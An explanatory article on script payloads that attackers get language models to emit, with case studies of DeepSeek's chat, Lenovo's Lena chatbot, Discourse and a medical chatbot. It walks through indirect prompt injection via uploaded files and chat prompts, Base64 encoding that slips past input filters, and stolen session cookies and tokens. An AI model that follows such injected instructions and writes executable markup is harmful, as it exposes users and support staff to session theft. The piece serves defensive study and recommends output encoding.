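# Delayed JavaScript payloads in the output of language models

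## What a delayed script payload is

A delayed script payload is script, usually JavaScript, that an attacker gets a large language model to include in its output. It runs later, when someone opens the output or another program processes it. Web applications use these models to answer customers, translate text and analyse users' posts, and they save much of the output in support tickets, reports and chat histories. The person whose browser runs the script may not have seen the prompt or know that a model wrote any part of the page.

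The underlying weakness is cross-site scripting (XSS), a flaw that lets an attacker's script run in another person's browser as if it belonged to the site that person is visiting. Web developers have dealt with it for more than two decades, mostly in comment boxes, search pages and profile fields. Model output is another way for such a script to get into a page.

### From prompt to sink

Suppose an online shop has a model write a short summary at the top of every support ticket for the staff who will handle it. An attacker wants a script to run in the browser of whoever opens the ticket. In the steps below, [SCRIPT HERE] stands in for the markup a real attacker would use.

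1. The attacker influences the model. He files a complaint about a late parcel and adds a sentence, addressed to the model, asking it to copy [SCRIPT HERE] into the summary. This is prompt injection, meaning text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when, as here, the text sits in a page or document that the model reads. PortSwigger's *Web LLM attacks*, a tutorial from a maker of security testing tools, gives the example of a web page with a hidden prompt: a user asks a model to describe the page, and the model replies with script aimed at that user.
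2. The model emits the markup. Its summary reads "Customer reports a late parcel. [SCRIPT HERE]". Nothing has run, because the model has only produced a string of characters. It might also have ignored the request, since the same prompt does not always yield the same output.
3. The application stores the summary in its database, where the characters are inert. They can stay there for a minute or a year.
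4. A person or a program opens the ticket. That may be a staff member the next morning, or a nightly job that turns tickets into e-mails.
5. A sink interprets the text. A sink is the point where a system reads text as code or markup, such as a browser's HTML parser or a template engine (a program that fills values into a page or message). If the application passes the summary on as markup, the script runs. If it passes the summary on as plain text, the staff member sees some odd characters after the word "parcel".

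An attack that succeeds at the first four steps still fails if the application treats the summary as text in the last step, when it builds the page.

### How a browser tells text from code

A browser receives a web page as a string of characters. In HTML, the language of web pages, tags mark the page's structure, and each tag opens with < and closes with >. The browser displays ordinary characters as text and uses the tags to build the page. Certain tags and attributes hold script, which the browser executes. *Cross Site Scripting*, a University of Wisconsin-Madison course text, therefore makes the server that generates the HTML responsible for neutralising the special characters or keeping them out, and says the user can do little. Developers have two standard ways of doing this. Output encoding rewrites the special characters so that the browser shows them as text, and sanitising keeps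 only the elements and attributes on an approved list.

The browser cannot make up for a server that omits this step. IEEE's *Cross-site Scripting* explains that the browser cannot independently distinguish script the site meant to deliver from script an attacker inserted through unvalidated input. Both arrive in the same page from the same server.

Formatting makes model output harder for the server to handle. Many developers of chat applications want answers with headings, links and tables, so they have the model write Markdown, a light notation that the application converts to HTML. The application therefore cannot display everything as plain text, and the developer has to decide which markup to let through.

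The data a script can access depends on the origin it runs in. PortSwigger's *Same-origin policy (SOP)* explains that browsers prevent code on one origin from accessing data from another. W3C's *Same Origin Policy* defines an origin as the combination of scheme, host and port in a web address. A page at http://example.com therefore cannot access a page at https://example.com, because the schemes differ. According to W3C, the general aim is to let people visit a site they do not trust without exposing their sessions on honest sites to it.

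This protection does not help against XSS, because the injected script arrives inside the site's own page and the browser gives it the site's origin. The script can read what the page displays and send requests to the site as the logged-in user. In the shop example, a script in the ticket summary would have the staff member's permissions, which are probably broader than those of the customer who filed the ticket.

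Three browser features affect how much damage the script can do. A cookie is a small value that a site stores in the browser, which sends it back with later requests. Sites use cookies to recognise logged-in users, so a script that can read the session cookie may be able to take over the session. A Content Security Policy (CSP) is a rule from the site that limits which scripts and other resources the browser may load or run. A sandboxed frame is an embedded page with reduced rights, which developers use to display untrusted content.

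### Reflected, stored and DOM-based XSS

Security texts classify XSS by the route the script takes. In reflected XSS, the server returns the attacker's input at once, for example on a search page that repeats the search term. In stored XSS, the application saves the script and serves it each time someone views the saved content. CodePath's training guide explains that reflected script runs immediately when the data comes in, while stored script runs later, when the application retrieves it. A delayed payload that reaches a browser from saved model output is therefore nearly always stored XSS.

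DOM-based XSS involves the Document Object Model, the structure that a browser builds from a page and that scripts on the page can change. Woltjer, in *Cross-Site Scripting (XSS)*, a researcher's handbook, describes it as a variant that works through the page's own JavaScript code. That code inserts data into the page in a way that makes the browser parse it as markup. The category overlaps with the other two because "stored" describes where the payload waited and "DOM-based" describes where the unsafe insertion happened. For example, a payload is both stored and DOM-based if a chat page loads it from an old conversation and inserts it through an unsafe function.

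Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, apply the three types of XSS to model output. The XSS is reflected if the chat page renders the reply immediately, and they put a case from DeepSeek's chat in this category. It is stored if the application saves the output as a report, ticket, comment, generated document or chat history entry and later shows it unsanitised to another user. It is DOM-based if client-side code inserts the reply into the page through an unsafe function.

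The seriousness of a finding also depends on whose browser runs the script. Self-XSS is script that runs only in the browser of the person who entered it. Someone who gets a chatbot to return script that runs in their own browser has shown that the sink is unsafe, but hasn't attacked anyone. To harm another person, they need a way to get the script into that person's browser, such as indirect prompt injection or saved output that other people open.

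### Three sources of delay

Delay can enter in three ways, which call for different checks.

The simplest delayed payload is a script in saved output that someone displays later. It runs as soon as a browser parses it, so the delay lasts only until someone opens the record. The clearest public example concerns Discourse, an open-source forum platform that can have a model triage posts and flag some for staff. MITRE's *Discourse has Stored XSS in AI Triage Automation* (2026), an entry in the public CVE catalogue of software vulnerabilities, reports that Discourse displayed the model's raw output in the review queue without adequate sanitising. The code passed the output through a function that marks a string as safe HTML. An attacker could use prompt injection to make the model return a script, which would run when an administrator or moderator viewed the flagged post, so the delay depended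 on when staff checked the queue. MITRE lists fixed versions and rates the flaw 5.1 out of 10, a medium severity. An assessment added to the entry by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded no exploitation as of March 20, 2026.

Two other findings have the same structure. Testers at the security firm Securitum kept prompting an AI agent until it wrote executable JavaScript into a stored "Proposed changes" panel. Tenable (2024) found that the developers of DevikaAI, an AI coding assistant, sanitised users' input but not the model's displayed replies. Tenable says stored XSS "may be possible" there, depending on the model and the prompt. It does not describe a second user who would open the saved message, and without one the flaw could amount to self-XSS.

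A script can also create the delay itself by waiting for a date or a condition. This is easy to write, since a script can read the clock or check which user is logged in. But script in a page stops when the user closes the page, so a payload meant for next month would have to be in saved output and check the date each time someone opened it. It might get past a reviewer who opened the record early and saw nothing happen. None of the accounts from MITRE, Tenable and Securitum describes this. The closest example is in Securitum's account, where some of the stored script was in attributes that fire on an event, such as the pointer passing over an element. That is a condition of a sort, but such attributes are an ordinary feature of web pages and don't act as timers.

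In the remaining variety, the application stores an instruction rather than a script. Some assistants keep a memory of earlier conversations, and an attacker who gets a sentence into that memory can influence what the model writes in a later session. *Hacking ChatGPT by Planting False Memories into Its Data*, by Schneier, describes how a researcher did this to ChatGPT, whose macOS app then sent all of a user's later input and output to a server the researcher chose. That attack leaked text without having the model write script. In a related scenario constructed by Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, a malicious web page writes a false payment address into an assistant's memory, and the assistant repeats it when the user later asks how to pay. They call the memory write and the harm "temporally decoupled". An attacker could in principle store an instruction to emit script, and checking the saved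 text for markup would find nothing, because the model would not write the markup until the later session.

The documented cases of delayed script all involve saved output. There is a real precedent for stored instructions, but it had a different effect. Script that waits for a date is still only a possibility, inferred from how browsers work.

### Names and classifications

A delayed script payload is informally called a "time bomb", a malware term for hostile code that activates at a set time. The name does not fit well, because the Discourse payload had no timer and would have run as soon as a moderator opened the queue. The established sources do not use the term for model output either. MITRE and Tenable use "stored XSS", and PortSwigger uses "insecure output handling".

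The most widely cited classification comes from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a community organisation that publishes ranked lists of security risks. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* defines the risk as "insufficient validation, sanitization, and handling of the outputs generated by large language models" before other components and systems receive them. Its examples include JavaScript or Markdown that a browser interprets, as well as model output that an application enters into a system shell, runs as a database query, builds into a file path or places in an e-mail template. OWASP separates this risk from overreliance, in which people or systems depend too much on the output being correct, so the risk applies even to an accurate ticket summary if it contains script.

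An earlier edition of OWASP's list included the entry as *LLM02*, "Insecure Output Handling". The current edition, which OWASP (2026) dates August 3, 2026, puts it last, as LLM10:2026. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an analysis by a vendor of security scanners, calls this the furthest fall on the list. The analysis also reports that the entry's scope grew to include terminals that interpret control sequences in model output, and display programs that automatically fetch outside resources referenced in the output.

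Invicti attributes the fall from fifth to tenth to the greater urgency of everything ranked above it, and rejects the idea that the problem is going away. The ranking method gives some support to caution, since three-quarters of the weight comes from a vote among practitioners and one-quarter from 7,714 recorded incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. A position in the list is also relative, so it can fall while the number of flaws stays the same or rises. Invicti does not break down how the vote and the incidents each affected this entry's position, so the reason for its fall remains partly a matter of opinion.

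A single flaw can also fall into more than one category. MITRE files the Discourse flaw under CWE-79, the standard catalogue number for XSS. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), a survey of web security around language models, maps improper output handling to the catalogue's entries for faulty output encoding and unsafe reading of serialised data, but lists CWE-79 under prompt injection. Neither choice is wrong, because the Discourse attack needed both a prompt injection at the start and an unsafe display at the end. An incident count that allows one label per case will therefore understate one of the two.

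### What the model adds to an old flaw

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian argued in August 2026 that the model usually does not create the vulnerability. They call it a mediation layer, meaning that it transforms text an attacker controls and passes the result to a component that was already unsafe. For XSS, the model may generate, decode, transform or just preserve the script, but the XSS occurs only when the application renders the result as executable content. They apply the same reasoning to database queries, server-side templates, operating-system commands and several other classic weaknesses. Singh and colleagues also describe models as intermediaries, and add that models amplify old web vulnerabilities.

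The Discourse case fits the thesis closely. The same flaw would exist without the model if the review queue displayed a moderator's free-text note through the same function. The damage would also be the same, because script can do the same things in the victim's browser whether it came through a model or from a comment box.

The experiment by Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian supports the thesis less directly, since it tests a different weakness, in which an attacker gets a server to fetch internal addresses. They built a deliberately vulnerable concert-ticket site with an AI assistant and ran it with seven models in April 2026, ten trials for each attack. Llama 3.3 70B carried out all four kinds of direct attack in every trial, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 carried out none. The site had the same flaw throughout, so the choice of model changed only the attacks' chance of success. Stricter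 instructions to the model stopped the direct attacks but gave mixed results when the attacker hid text in a stored review. Successes against GPT-oss 120B fell from five in ten to none, but those against Llama rose from six to ten. These figures are rough, because ten trials within a single conversation are not independent. They do suggest that a model that resists attacks can hide an unsafe sink, which may become exploitable when the developer switches models.

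DevikaAI fits the thesis less well. Its developers had filtered the input field with DOMPurify, a reputable sanitising library, which blocked script typed in directly. Tenable got around the filter by typing an encoded string that contained no markup and having the model decode it, so the markup first appeared in the model's reply. The flaw was still the unsafe display of replies, and sanitising them would have fixed it. But an application that showed only users' own filtered text would have been safe from this trick, and adding a model made it vulnerable again. The thesis can't be put much more strongly than "usually does not create", which is how Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian word it.

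The payload comes from a new direction, the model's replies. Developers have learned to distrust what visitors type, and the DevikaAI filter is an example. But many treat the model as part of their own system and don't apply the same distrust to its replies. Quarkslab's *From Prompt to Pwned* reproduces this mistake in a mock medical assistant, built to mirror flaws that the security firm had found in a client's product. The chat component on the server accepts the model's output without checking it. The model's input may have come from a customer, an e-mail or a web page, and rewording it hides its origin without removing the attacker's influence. OWASP's first piece of advice on output handling is to treat the model as any other user, so the summary of the shop's ticket needs the same handling as the complaint itself.

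## Script that ran at once in DeepSeek's chat

In November 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Lite, in its web chat. About two weeks later Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, reported in *DeepSeek AI*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, that the chat page executed script from the model's replies. The post was public by November 30, the date on *New AI Reasoning Model Raises Security Concerns* (2024), an unsigned piece that appears to summarise it. The Hacker News, a security news site, called the flaw "now-patched" on December 9. The script ran as soon as the reply appeared, with no storage step between prompt and sink.

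### How the model came to write the markup

Rehberger began by asking the model for a list of standard XSS test strings, which security testers keep in reference sheets. When the model wrote them out, the page treated at least one as markup instead of text and ran the script inside it. Rehberger had not typed any script himself. The model could presumably reproduce the strings from its training data, since such sheets are common on the web.

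So far this was only self-XSS, because Rehberger had attacked his own browser. An attacker can't normally type into someone else's chat, so to reach another user, the attacker has to put the instruction into something that the user asks the model to read.

DeepSeek's chat accepted uploaded documents, so Rehberger used a text file to instruct the model to decode a string and reply with only the result. The string was markup containing script, written in Base64, a common encoding that represents any data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The model decoded the string and replied with the markup.

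A real attacker might send such a file as a job application or a price list and wait for the recipient to ask DeepSeek for a summary. That would be harder than the demonstration. The text Rehberger prints is just the instruction and the encoded string, which would look odd to anyone who opened the file. An attacker would want to hide both in ordinary prose, and the model would then have to follow the hidden instruction as well as, or instead of, the user's question. Rehberger's post shows that the attack was possible but gives no success rate.

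A web page can carry the instruction too, if the assistant reads pages for its users. According to The Hacker News' *ChatGPhish Vulnerability Turns ChatGPT Web Summaries Into a Phishing Surface* (2026), the security firm Permiso found that ChatGPT's page trusted links and images from any outside page the assistant had just summarised. It made the links clickable and fetched the images automatically. The user only had to ask for a summary, though no script ran in this case.

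### Why the browser ran it as DeepSeek's own script

The markup in Rehberger's file was a frame. Browsers isolate embedded pages from a different origin, but the page in this frame had DeepSeek's origin, so the browser did not isolate it.

A browser usually takes a frame's origin from the address of the page it fetches. Browsers also accept an address that consists of script, which has no host to supply an origin. W3C's *5.3 Origin* (2012), from a draft of the HTML5 standard, gives a document created this way the origin of the script in the address. In Rehberger's demonstration that was the origin of the chat page, chat.deepseek.com, so the script had the same access as DeepSeek's own code.

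A developer can sandbox a frame to remove these rights. But this frame was part of the model's reply, so the attacker chose its attributes and could leave out the sandbox. DeepSeek's mistake was inserting the reply into the page as markup.

### From the token to the account

DeepSeek's chat recognised logged-in users by a session token kept in local storage, where the browser saves values for a site's own pages. Any script running under the site's origin can read local storage, and the site can't hide values there from scripts as it can with cookies. Rehberger examined the cookies and storage with the browser's developer tools and found by experiment that this token alone was enough to take over a session. His script read the token and any cookies that weren't hidden from scripts.

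An attacker who copied a token of this kind into their own browser could use the account without knowing the password, and could presumably read the user's saved conversations. They would still have access after the user closed the page, since a copied token works until it expires or the server cancels it.

Rehberger's script displayed the token in a dialog box on the user's own screen. He described sending it to another server as an easy addition that he left out. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper that lists his blog among its affiliations, describes the script as sending the token to the attacker, but the script printed in the Embrace The Red post does not do this. "Account takeover" is still a fair description of what the flaw allowed, since a script with the site's origin can normally send data out, but Rehberger did not demonstrate a full takeover.

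### What DeepSeek changed

Rehberger could not find a channel for security reports, so he used the "Contact Us" feature in the app. He and the company exchanged a few messages, and DeepSeek fixed the flaw a day later. He does not explain what the company changed. It might have encoded the replies, sanitised them or only blocked frames, and these fixes would give very different protection against later payloads.

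Two later entries in the CVE catalogue concern script in DeepSeek's output. One of them, MITRE's *CVE-2025-26210* (2025), published in September, covers versions from R1 to V3.1 and reports that JavaScript ran on the domain run-html-chat.deepseeksvc.com. MITRE marks the entry as disputed because some third parties regard this as intended behaviour. Their view is reasonable, since the name suggests a place for running HTML, and the host differs from that of the chat page, so the browser would keep the script away from the token in the chat's local storage. CISA nevertheless scored the flaw 8.8 out of 10, with a high impact on confidentiality, which is hard to justify unless the separate domain holds something valuable. MITRE does not connect the domain with Rehberger's report, though DeepSeek may have introduced it in response.

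MITRE's *CVE-2025-63872* (December 2025) describes script that ran in DeepSeek V3.2 through SVG written by the model. SVG is a markup-based image format that can contain script. CISA scored the flaw 6.1 and recorded no exploitation. The entry lists no fix and does not name the domain where the script ran, so it is unclear whether the script could have reached a session token. A site that had blocked only frames in response to Rehberger's payload would still have been vulnerable to this one.

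Both entries identify the affected product by model version, which is a little misleading because the flaw is in the page that displays the replies.

### Why checking the prompt was not enough

Rehberger encoded his string because obvious script in a prompt often triggers a web application firewall, a filter that screens incoming requests, and many models and applications also reject it. The encoded string contained no tags for a filter to find. As in the DevikaAI case, the markup first appeared in the model's reply.

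A filter that decoded Base64 before checking would catch this file, but a model can transform text in more ways than a filter can undo. The model can translate, join fragments from different parts of a document, replace characters by a rule, or write a script from a plain-English description.

Rehberger's opening test is even harder to filter, because the prompt contained no payload, encoded or otherwise, and the model supplied the strings itself. A filter would have to predict the reply from the request. It could block every question about XSS, but that would also block legitimate questions from web developers, whose answers are harmless on a page that displays them as text.

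McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu (2025), in *Prompt Injection 2.0*, draw the same lesson from the case, that input validation mainly checks what users provide and misses what the model produces. They also claim that CSP fails because it whitelists AI-generated content. This is doubtful, because a CSP distinguishes scripts by where they come from and how the page includes them, not by whether a model wrote them. A strict policy would have blocked script in a frame's address, so DeepSeek's chat page probably had a loose policy or none.

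Telling the model not to write script also has limits. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian suggest a rule against producing HTML or JavaScript, but only as a guardrail, not as the security boundary, which fits the mixed results of their own experiment. They also found that the validators in Guardrails AI, a framework of ready-made checks for model applications, did not directly apply to most of the attacks they studied. The exception was a validator for database queries. They consider measures in the application's own code the most important, because these do not depend on the model following instructions. For XSS, that means encoding or sanitising the output before the page displays it.

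*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* focuses more on the input. It classes the case partly as a failure of "complete mediation", the principle that every request crossing a security boundary must be checked, because the encoded data was meant to get past input filtering. But the reply also crossed a boundary when it entered the page, and a check there would have stopped both the uploaded file and the opening test. The paper's proposed defence, a strict separation between uploaded files and executable web code, is closer to such a check. The paper warns that this separation is hard to achieve end to end while models mix instructions with data. That is true of prompt injection in general, but a page can display a reply as text without the model having to separate the two.

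The attack relied on both prompt injection and unsafe display of the output, and only the unsafe display has a reliable fix. Rehberger argued in *Trust No AI* (2024) that prompt injection has no deterministic fix, whereas developers can get precise guidance on preventing SQL injection, an older attack on database queries. XSS is like SQL injection here, since web developers know how to display untrusted text safely. The same paper cites the DeepSeek takeover as a reason to encode output properly. Unlike a filter that looks for attacks, encoding does not have to recognise a payload, because it treats all special characters alike.

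### From reflected to stored XSS

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian call this case "reflected XSS". The label fits the demonstration because the script ran in the uploader's own browser, moments after the upload. The fit is not exact, though, because the model decoded the attacker's string before returning it. The flaw may also have been DOM-based, but Rehberger does not describe how DeepSeek built the page.

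Whether such a flaw is self-XSS depends on who can supply the content. *CVE-2025-51858* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes a similar flaw in the chat service ChatPlayground.ai and labels it self-XSS. There, script in an SVG file's contents ran after someone sent them through the chat. Rehberger's opening test fits that label too, but his uploaded file does not, because an attacker could write the file and someone else could upload it. The ChatPlayground flaw would also stop being self-XSS if an attacker could get the SVG into another user's chat.

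The DeepSeek flaw would become stored XSS only if the application saved the reply and later displayed it through a sink that still parsed it as markup. Suppose a purchasing clerk asks an assistant to summarise a supplier's document, and the reply contains [SCRIPT HERE]. The clerk sees a plain-text preview, so the script doesn't run, and saves the summary as a report. A week later a manager opens the report in a dashboard that renders HTML, and the script runs with the manager's permissions. The document, injection and reply could be of the same kind as in Rehberger's demonstration, but here the application saved the reply and someone else opened it.

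A ticket or a comment would work the same way. A script in chat history might run again each time someone opens the conversation, which would make the XSS stored. Rehberger does not report whether reopening his conversation ran the script again. Stored XSS adds no new victim if only the original user can open the conversation, but it can also reach colleagues or support staff if they have access.

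The attack is also easier when an application saves replies for others to read. In DeepSeek's chat, the attacker needed a victim who would upload a file. With saved replies, the attacker can type the prompt themselves, check that the model has produced the script, and leave it for whoever opens the record, even someone who never uses the assistant.

Storing the replies also makes the problem harder to fix. A developer may stop new attacks by improving the prompt filter or switching to a model that refuses to write script. But scripts in replies already in the database will still run the next time someone views them, unless the developer cleans the records or makes the display safe.

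## Script that ran when a support agent opened a Lenovo chat

Lena, the customer service chatbot on Lenovo's website, saved its replies, and support staff later opened them. In August 2025 the security news site Cybernews reported that a single prompt could plant script in a saved Lena conversation. The script ran in the customer's browser, then again in the browser of the human support agent who took over the chat. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, holds a full copy of the report under the title *Lenovo “Lena” AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (2025).

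The researchers found the flaw on July 22 and told Lenovo the same day, according to ITPro's *Flaw in Lenovo’s customer service AI chatbot could let hackers run malicious*. Lenovo acknowledged the report on August 6 and had mitigated the flaw by August 18, the day Cybernews published. BetaNews' *Lenovo's Lena AI chatbot had weakness that let attackers hijack sessions* (2025) credits Lenovo with a quick response, which is generous given that Lenovo took fifteen days to acknowledge the report. Support staff may have been exposed for up to four weeks after Lenovo learned of the flaw, and for an unknown time before that.

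### What the prompt asked for

The prompt was about 400 characters long and had four parts. The first was an ordinary question about a laptop's specifications. The second was an instruction for Lena to answer in HTML, JSON (a format for structured data) and plain text, in the order that Lenovo's server expected. The third was a set of instructions for including an image from a nonexistent address, with script for the browser to run when the image failed to load. The last was an insistence that the customer needed to see the image.

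The request about formats was probably meant to get the markup through the server intact. Many chat applications expect a model's reply in a fixed structure, and a reply in a different structure might reach the page as plain text or not at all. The researchers presumably worked out Lenovo's structure beforehand, though Cybernews does not explain how.

The script ran without a click because a broken image triggered it. Like some of the script in Securitum's test, it waited for an event, but this event, the image failing to load, happened by itself moments after the page opened. The script then sent the page's cookies to the attacker's server in the address of a request.

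Lena only wrote markup, and the browser that displayed it read its own cookies and sent them. The attack did not require the model to have the cookies, although TechRadar's *Lenovo's Lena AI chatbot could be turned into a secret hacker* describes Lena as having "shared" them. This affects the choice of defence. In CSO Online's *Lenovo chatbot breach highlights AI security blind spots in customer-facing systems*, Melissa Ruzzi of the security firm AppOmni advises companies to monitor and control the data their AI can access, which is sensible for other attacks but would not have protected these cookies.

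Reports also differ on who wrote the payload. London Loves Tech's opinion piece *Lenovo’s AI chatbot just opened the door to the next big cyberstorm* (2025) calls the chatbot its author and coins the term "self-weaponizing content". Cybernews describes Lena accepting "our malicious payload", and the prompt apparently contained the image markup, so Lena mostly repeated what the researchers gave it. A filter on customers' messages could therefore have detected the markup. This makes the case more like ordinary XSS than the DeepSeek case was, since there the model decoded a string that contained no visible markup.

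It is also unclear how much the insistent ending helped. CPO Magazine's *Researchers Able to Abuse Lenovo’s “People-Pleasing” AI Chatbot* infers that Lena had some guardrails and that persistence overcame them, but Cybernews does not report that Lena refused a version without the ending, so the prompt might have worked without it.

### From the reply to the agent's browser

Lena replied with the markup, and Lenovo's server saved the reply in the conversation history. When the customer's browser displayed the reply, the image failed to load and the script sent off that browser's cookies, which at this stage was only self-XSS.

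The attacker then asked for a human agent. When an agent accepted the chat, the agent's browser loaded the conversation history, including Lena's reply. The image failed to load again, and this time the script sent the agent's cookies. This second run makes the flaw stored XSS. GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind Lena, was not involved in the second run.

The script did not run until a support agent opened the chat. Cybernews does not say how long that took, but it might have been a few minutes if staff were on duty.

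A saved chat can appear in several places, and each is a separate sink. The customer sees it in a window on the website, while the agent probably sees it in a different program. In Lena's case both ran the script, so the researchers could see the flaw from the customer's side. If the customer's window had displayed the reply as text and only the agent's program had parsed it as HTML, an outside tester would have seen nothing wrong. Security testers call this blind XSS. They look for it by planting code that sends a harmless request to their own server, then waiting to see whether the request arrives from a page they can't see.

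### Why the handover raised the stakes

In the agent's browser, the script could reach whatever the agent's page and account allowed, so an attacker who started as an anonymous visitor could end up with an employee's access. Cybernews says a stolen agent session could give access to other customers' active chats, and possibly to past conversations and data. In the customer's browser, the script could reach little that the customer could not already see.

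Agents need this access to do their work. Lenovo's *Using LLM-based AI technology to enhance speed, quality, and convenience for customers*, a case study on a different chat system for the company's Premier Support service, says the system combines information to give agents "a holistic view of each customer". That view would also be useful to someone who stole an agent's session. Role-based access control limits what agents can open in that system, and the harm from a stolen session depends on how narrowly a company sets those limits.

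Agents also take over chats as a normal part of their job. Lenovo's case study describes a chat that gathers information from customers so that agents can deal with their problems right away, which only helps if agents read that information. An attacker therefore does not need a convincing story to persuade an agent to open the chat. Training staff to avoid suspicious links would not help much, because the agent only has to open a chat from the queue.

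There may be many such conversations. *Lenovo's AI-Native Support Services Transformation*, an analysis by the consultancy TBR, says that Lenovo uses AI automation in 98% of its more than 9.6 million weekly support interactions. Not all of these are chats, and TBR's figure does not show how many reach a person. If one in a hundred did, there would be about 96,000 handovers a week.

The attacker can also influence when the script runs. In the Discourse case, the payload did not run until a moderator checked the review queue. Lena's attacker could ask for an agent and watch the chat for one to join. An agent who has just joined is logged in, so the stolen cookie would probably still be valid.

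### What Cybernews tested and what it did not

Cybernews demonstrated the capture of session cookies. TechRadar and *Lenovo's Customer Service AI Chatbot Got Tricked Into Revealing Sensitive Information* (Fisher, 2025) both say that these included support agents' cookies. CPO Magazine instead says that an attacker could go on to obtain the agent's cookies. The Cybernews report is slightly ambiguous because it moves between what the researchers did and what "an attacker" would do, but it is fairly direct on this point: "Once you're transferred to a real agent, you're getting their session cookies as well."

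Cybernews says that someone with an agent's cookie could log in to the support platform without the agent's e-mail address, username or password, but does not report that its researchers did so. TechRadar's claim that the researchers were "essentially taking over their accounts" therefore goes beyond the evidence. The login would work if the cookie alone identified the session, as the token did in DeepSeek's chat, but could fail if Lenovo also checked the device or network a request came from.

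An attacker might not need to log in, since the script was already running in the agent's page. Cybernews says such a script could change what the agent sees, record keystrokes, redirect the agent to a phishing site, show fake error messages, and steal or alter customers' data. The researchers don't report testing these attacks, but they are well-known uses of XSS and most need no other vulnerability. Data theft would depend on what the agent's page could retrieve.

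The claims about Lenovo's wider network are much weaker. Cybernews says it "may also be possible" to execute system commands, install backdoors and move to other computers, but adds that the researchers tried none of this. Script in a web page cannot normally run commands on the computer that displays it. The attacker would also need something like a browser flaw, a support platform feature that runs commands, or an agent who installed a fake update. Some headlines gave this possibility as much weight as the cookie theft.

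London Loves Tech compares the attack to the computer worms of the early 2000s, which spread from machine to machine without human help, but Lena's payload stayed in one conversation and ran when someone opened that conversation. A script in an agent's browser might be able to post copies of itself into other chats, but Cybernews did not report that this happened.

### Lenovo's response

Lenovo confirmed the flaw. In a statement in Security Boulevard's *Flaw in Too-Trusting Lenovo Chatbot Could Have Let Hackers In* (2025), the company says it assessed the risk promptly and took corrective action, and thanks the researchers for letting it deploy a solution "without putting our customers at risk". Lenovo spokesman Stuart Gill gave CSO Online the same statement. ITPro asked for comment but got no reply before publication.

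Lenovo did not explain the fix, as TechRadar points out, so it is unclear whether the fix also neutralised scripts already in the history.

None of these accounts reports that a criminal used the flaw, and CPO Magazine says it is unclear whether anyone did before the fix. CSO Online's headline still uses the word "breach", and the automated labels in the OECD's *Lenovo AI Chatbot Vulnerability Exposes Users to Cyberattacks* (2025) are inconsistent. Most classify the case as an incident, which in the OECD's scheme means that harm has occurred. One classifies it as a hazard because the article it assesses describes no breach. The hazard label fits the public evidence better.

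Stored payloads remain in saved conversations, so Lenovo could have checked for misuse by searching those conversations for replies with markup that contacted outside servers. This would have found other attempts of this type, unless someone had deleted them. Lenovo did not mention such a search in its statement. Its assurance also covered only customers, although the most valuable sessions belonged to its support agents.

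### Which correction would have stopped each step

Cybernews blames the model's "people-pleasing" for the prompt's success, but calls the lack of robust input and output sanitising "the fundamental flaw". It names five failures, each matching a step in the attack. Correcting any one of them would have stopped this payload from delivering the cookies.

| Step | Failure that Cybernews named | Correction | Remaining weakness |
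|---|---|---|---|
| The customer sends the prompt | Improper sanitising of user input | Reject or neutralise markup in customers' messages | A model can still write markup from an encoded string or a description |
| Lena replies | Improper sanitising of chatbot output | Remove script, including script attached to events, from the reply | Any path that skips the sanitiser stays open |
| The server saves the reply | No check by the server on the chatbot's content | Accept only plain text or approved markup for storage | Older records may still contain script |
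| The agent's browser loads the chat | Running unverified code | Display the reply as text | Every page that shows the chat needs the same treatment |
| The browser sends the cookies | Loading content from arbitrary web resources | Use a CSP to restrict which servers the page may contact | The script may still run and act within the page |

Marking the cookie HttpOnly, so that scripts could not read it, would also have blocked the last step, but the script could still have acted in the agent's page.

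Cybernews also recommends limiting the length of customers' messages. A limit would have done little here, because an honest description of a faulty laptop can easily exceed 400 characters. The list of allowed characters that Cybernews proposes would probably have stopped this prompt, but it might also block messages containing pasted error messages or code.

Correcting the problem at the agent's browser protects staff most dependably, because it works whether the script came from Lena, the customer's own message or a record saved months earlier. Lenovo could have given agents a plain-text transcript at handover without losing much, since agents need to know what the customer asked and what Lena answered, but rarely need the original formatting.

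Security Boulevard repeats another of Cybernews' recommendations, that chatbots and related services should have only the permissions they need. This would not have stopped the script, but limiting agents' accounts in the same way would have reduced the number of customers whose data a stolen session could expose.

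## How a payload reaches another user in three business applications

Lenovo's support agents opened customers' chats as part of their job, so the script in Lena's reply could easily reach a second browser. Many chat applications have no such obvious route to another user, and a tester who gets a script to run in one has at first attacked only his own session. Three security tests of business applications produced different evidence that a script could go further. On a medical platform, it reached an administrator. In a document editor, an AI agent saved the script in a panel for reviewing changes, but the tester did not show it reaching a second user. On Eurostar's website, the testers inferred a route to other customers but did not try it.

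### A medical chatbot with an unguarded link

Quarkslab found the flaws while simulating an attack on a client's live system. Norak (2026), in *Articles by Norak*, dates the published account to June 5. The original model was no longer available by then, so the replies in the account come from a substitute model. They show how the attack worked, but not how often the original model would have complied.

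The testers used a tool called Spikee to send the chatbot many prepared prompts, and saw that the page turned Markdown in the replies into HTML, including images from outside addresses. This was already enough to leak data, because a prompt could ask the model to put a summary of the patient's medical data into an image's address, and the browser would send the summary to the attacker's server when it fetched the image. But the victim would have had to enter that prompt, so the testers kept looking.

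They then had the model reply with an iframe that had a JavaScript URL, the kind of markup Rehberger had used against DeepSeek, and the page ran the script. At first it ran only in the tester's own conversation, but other flaws let it reach other users.

| Flaw | What it contributed to the attack | What it allowed alone |
|---|---|---|
| No effective limit on prompts | The testers could try many prompts quickly | Heavy use at the client's expense |
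| Page displayed replies as markup | The model's text became running script | Self-XSS |
| No proper CSP | The browser had no rule against the script | Nothing |
| Scripts could read the login cookie | The script could copy the user's session | Nothing |
| No ownership check on conversations | Another user could open the tester's conversation | Users could read each other's medical chats |

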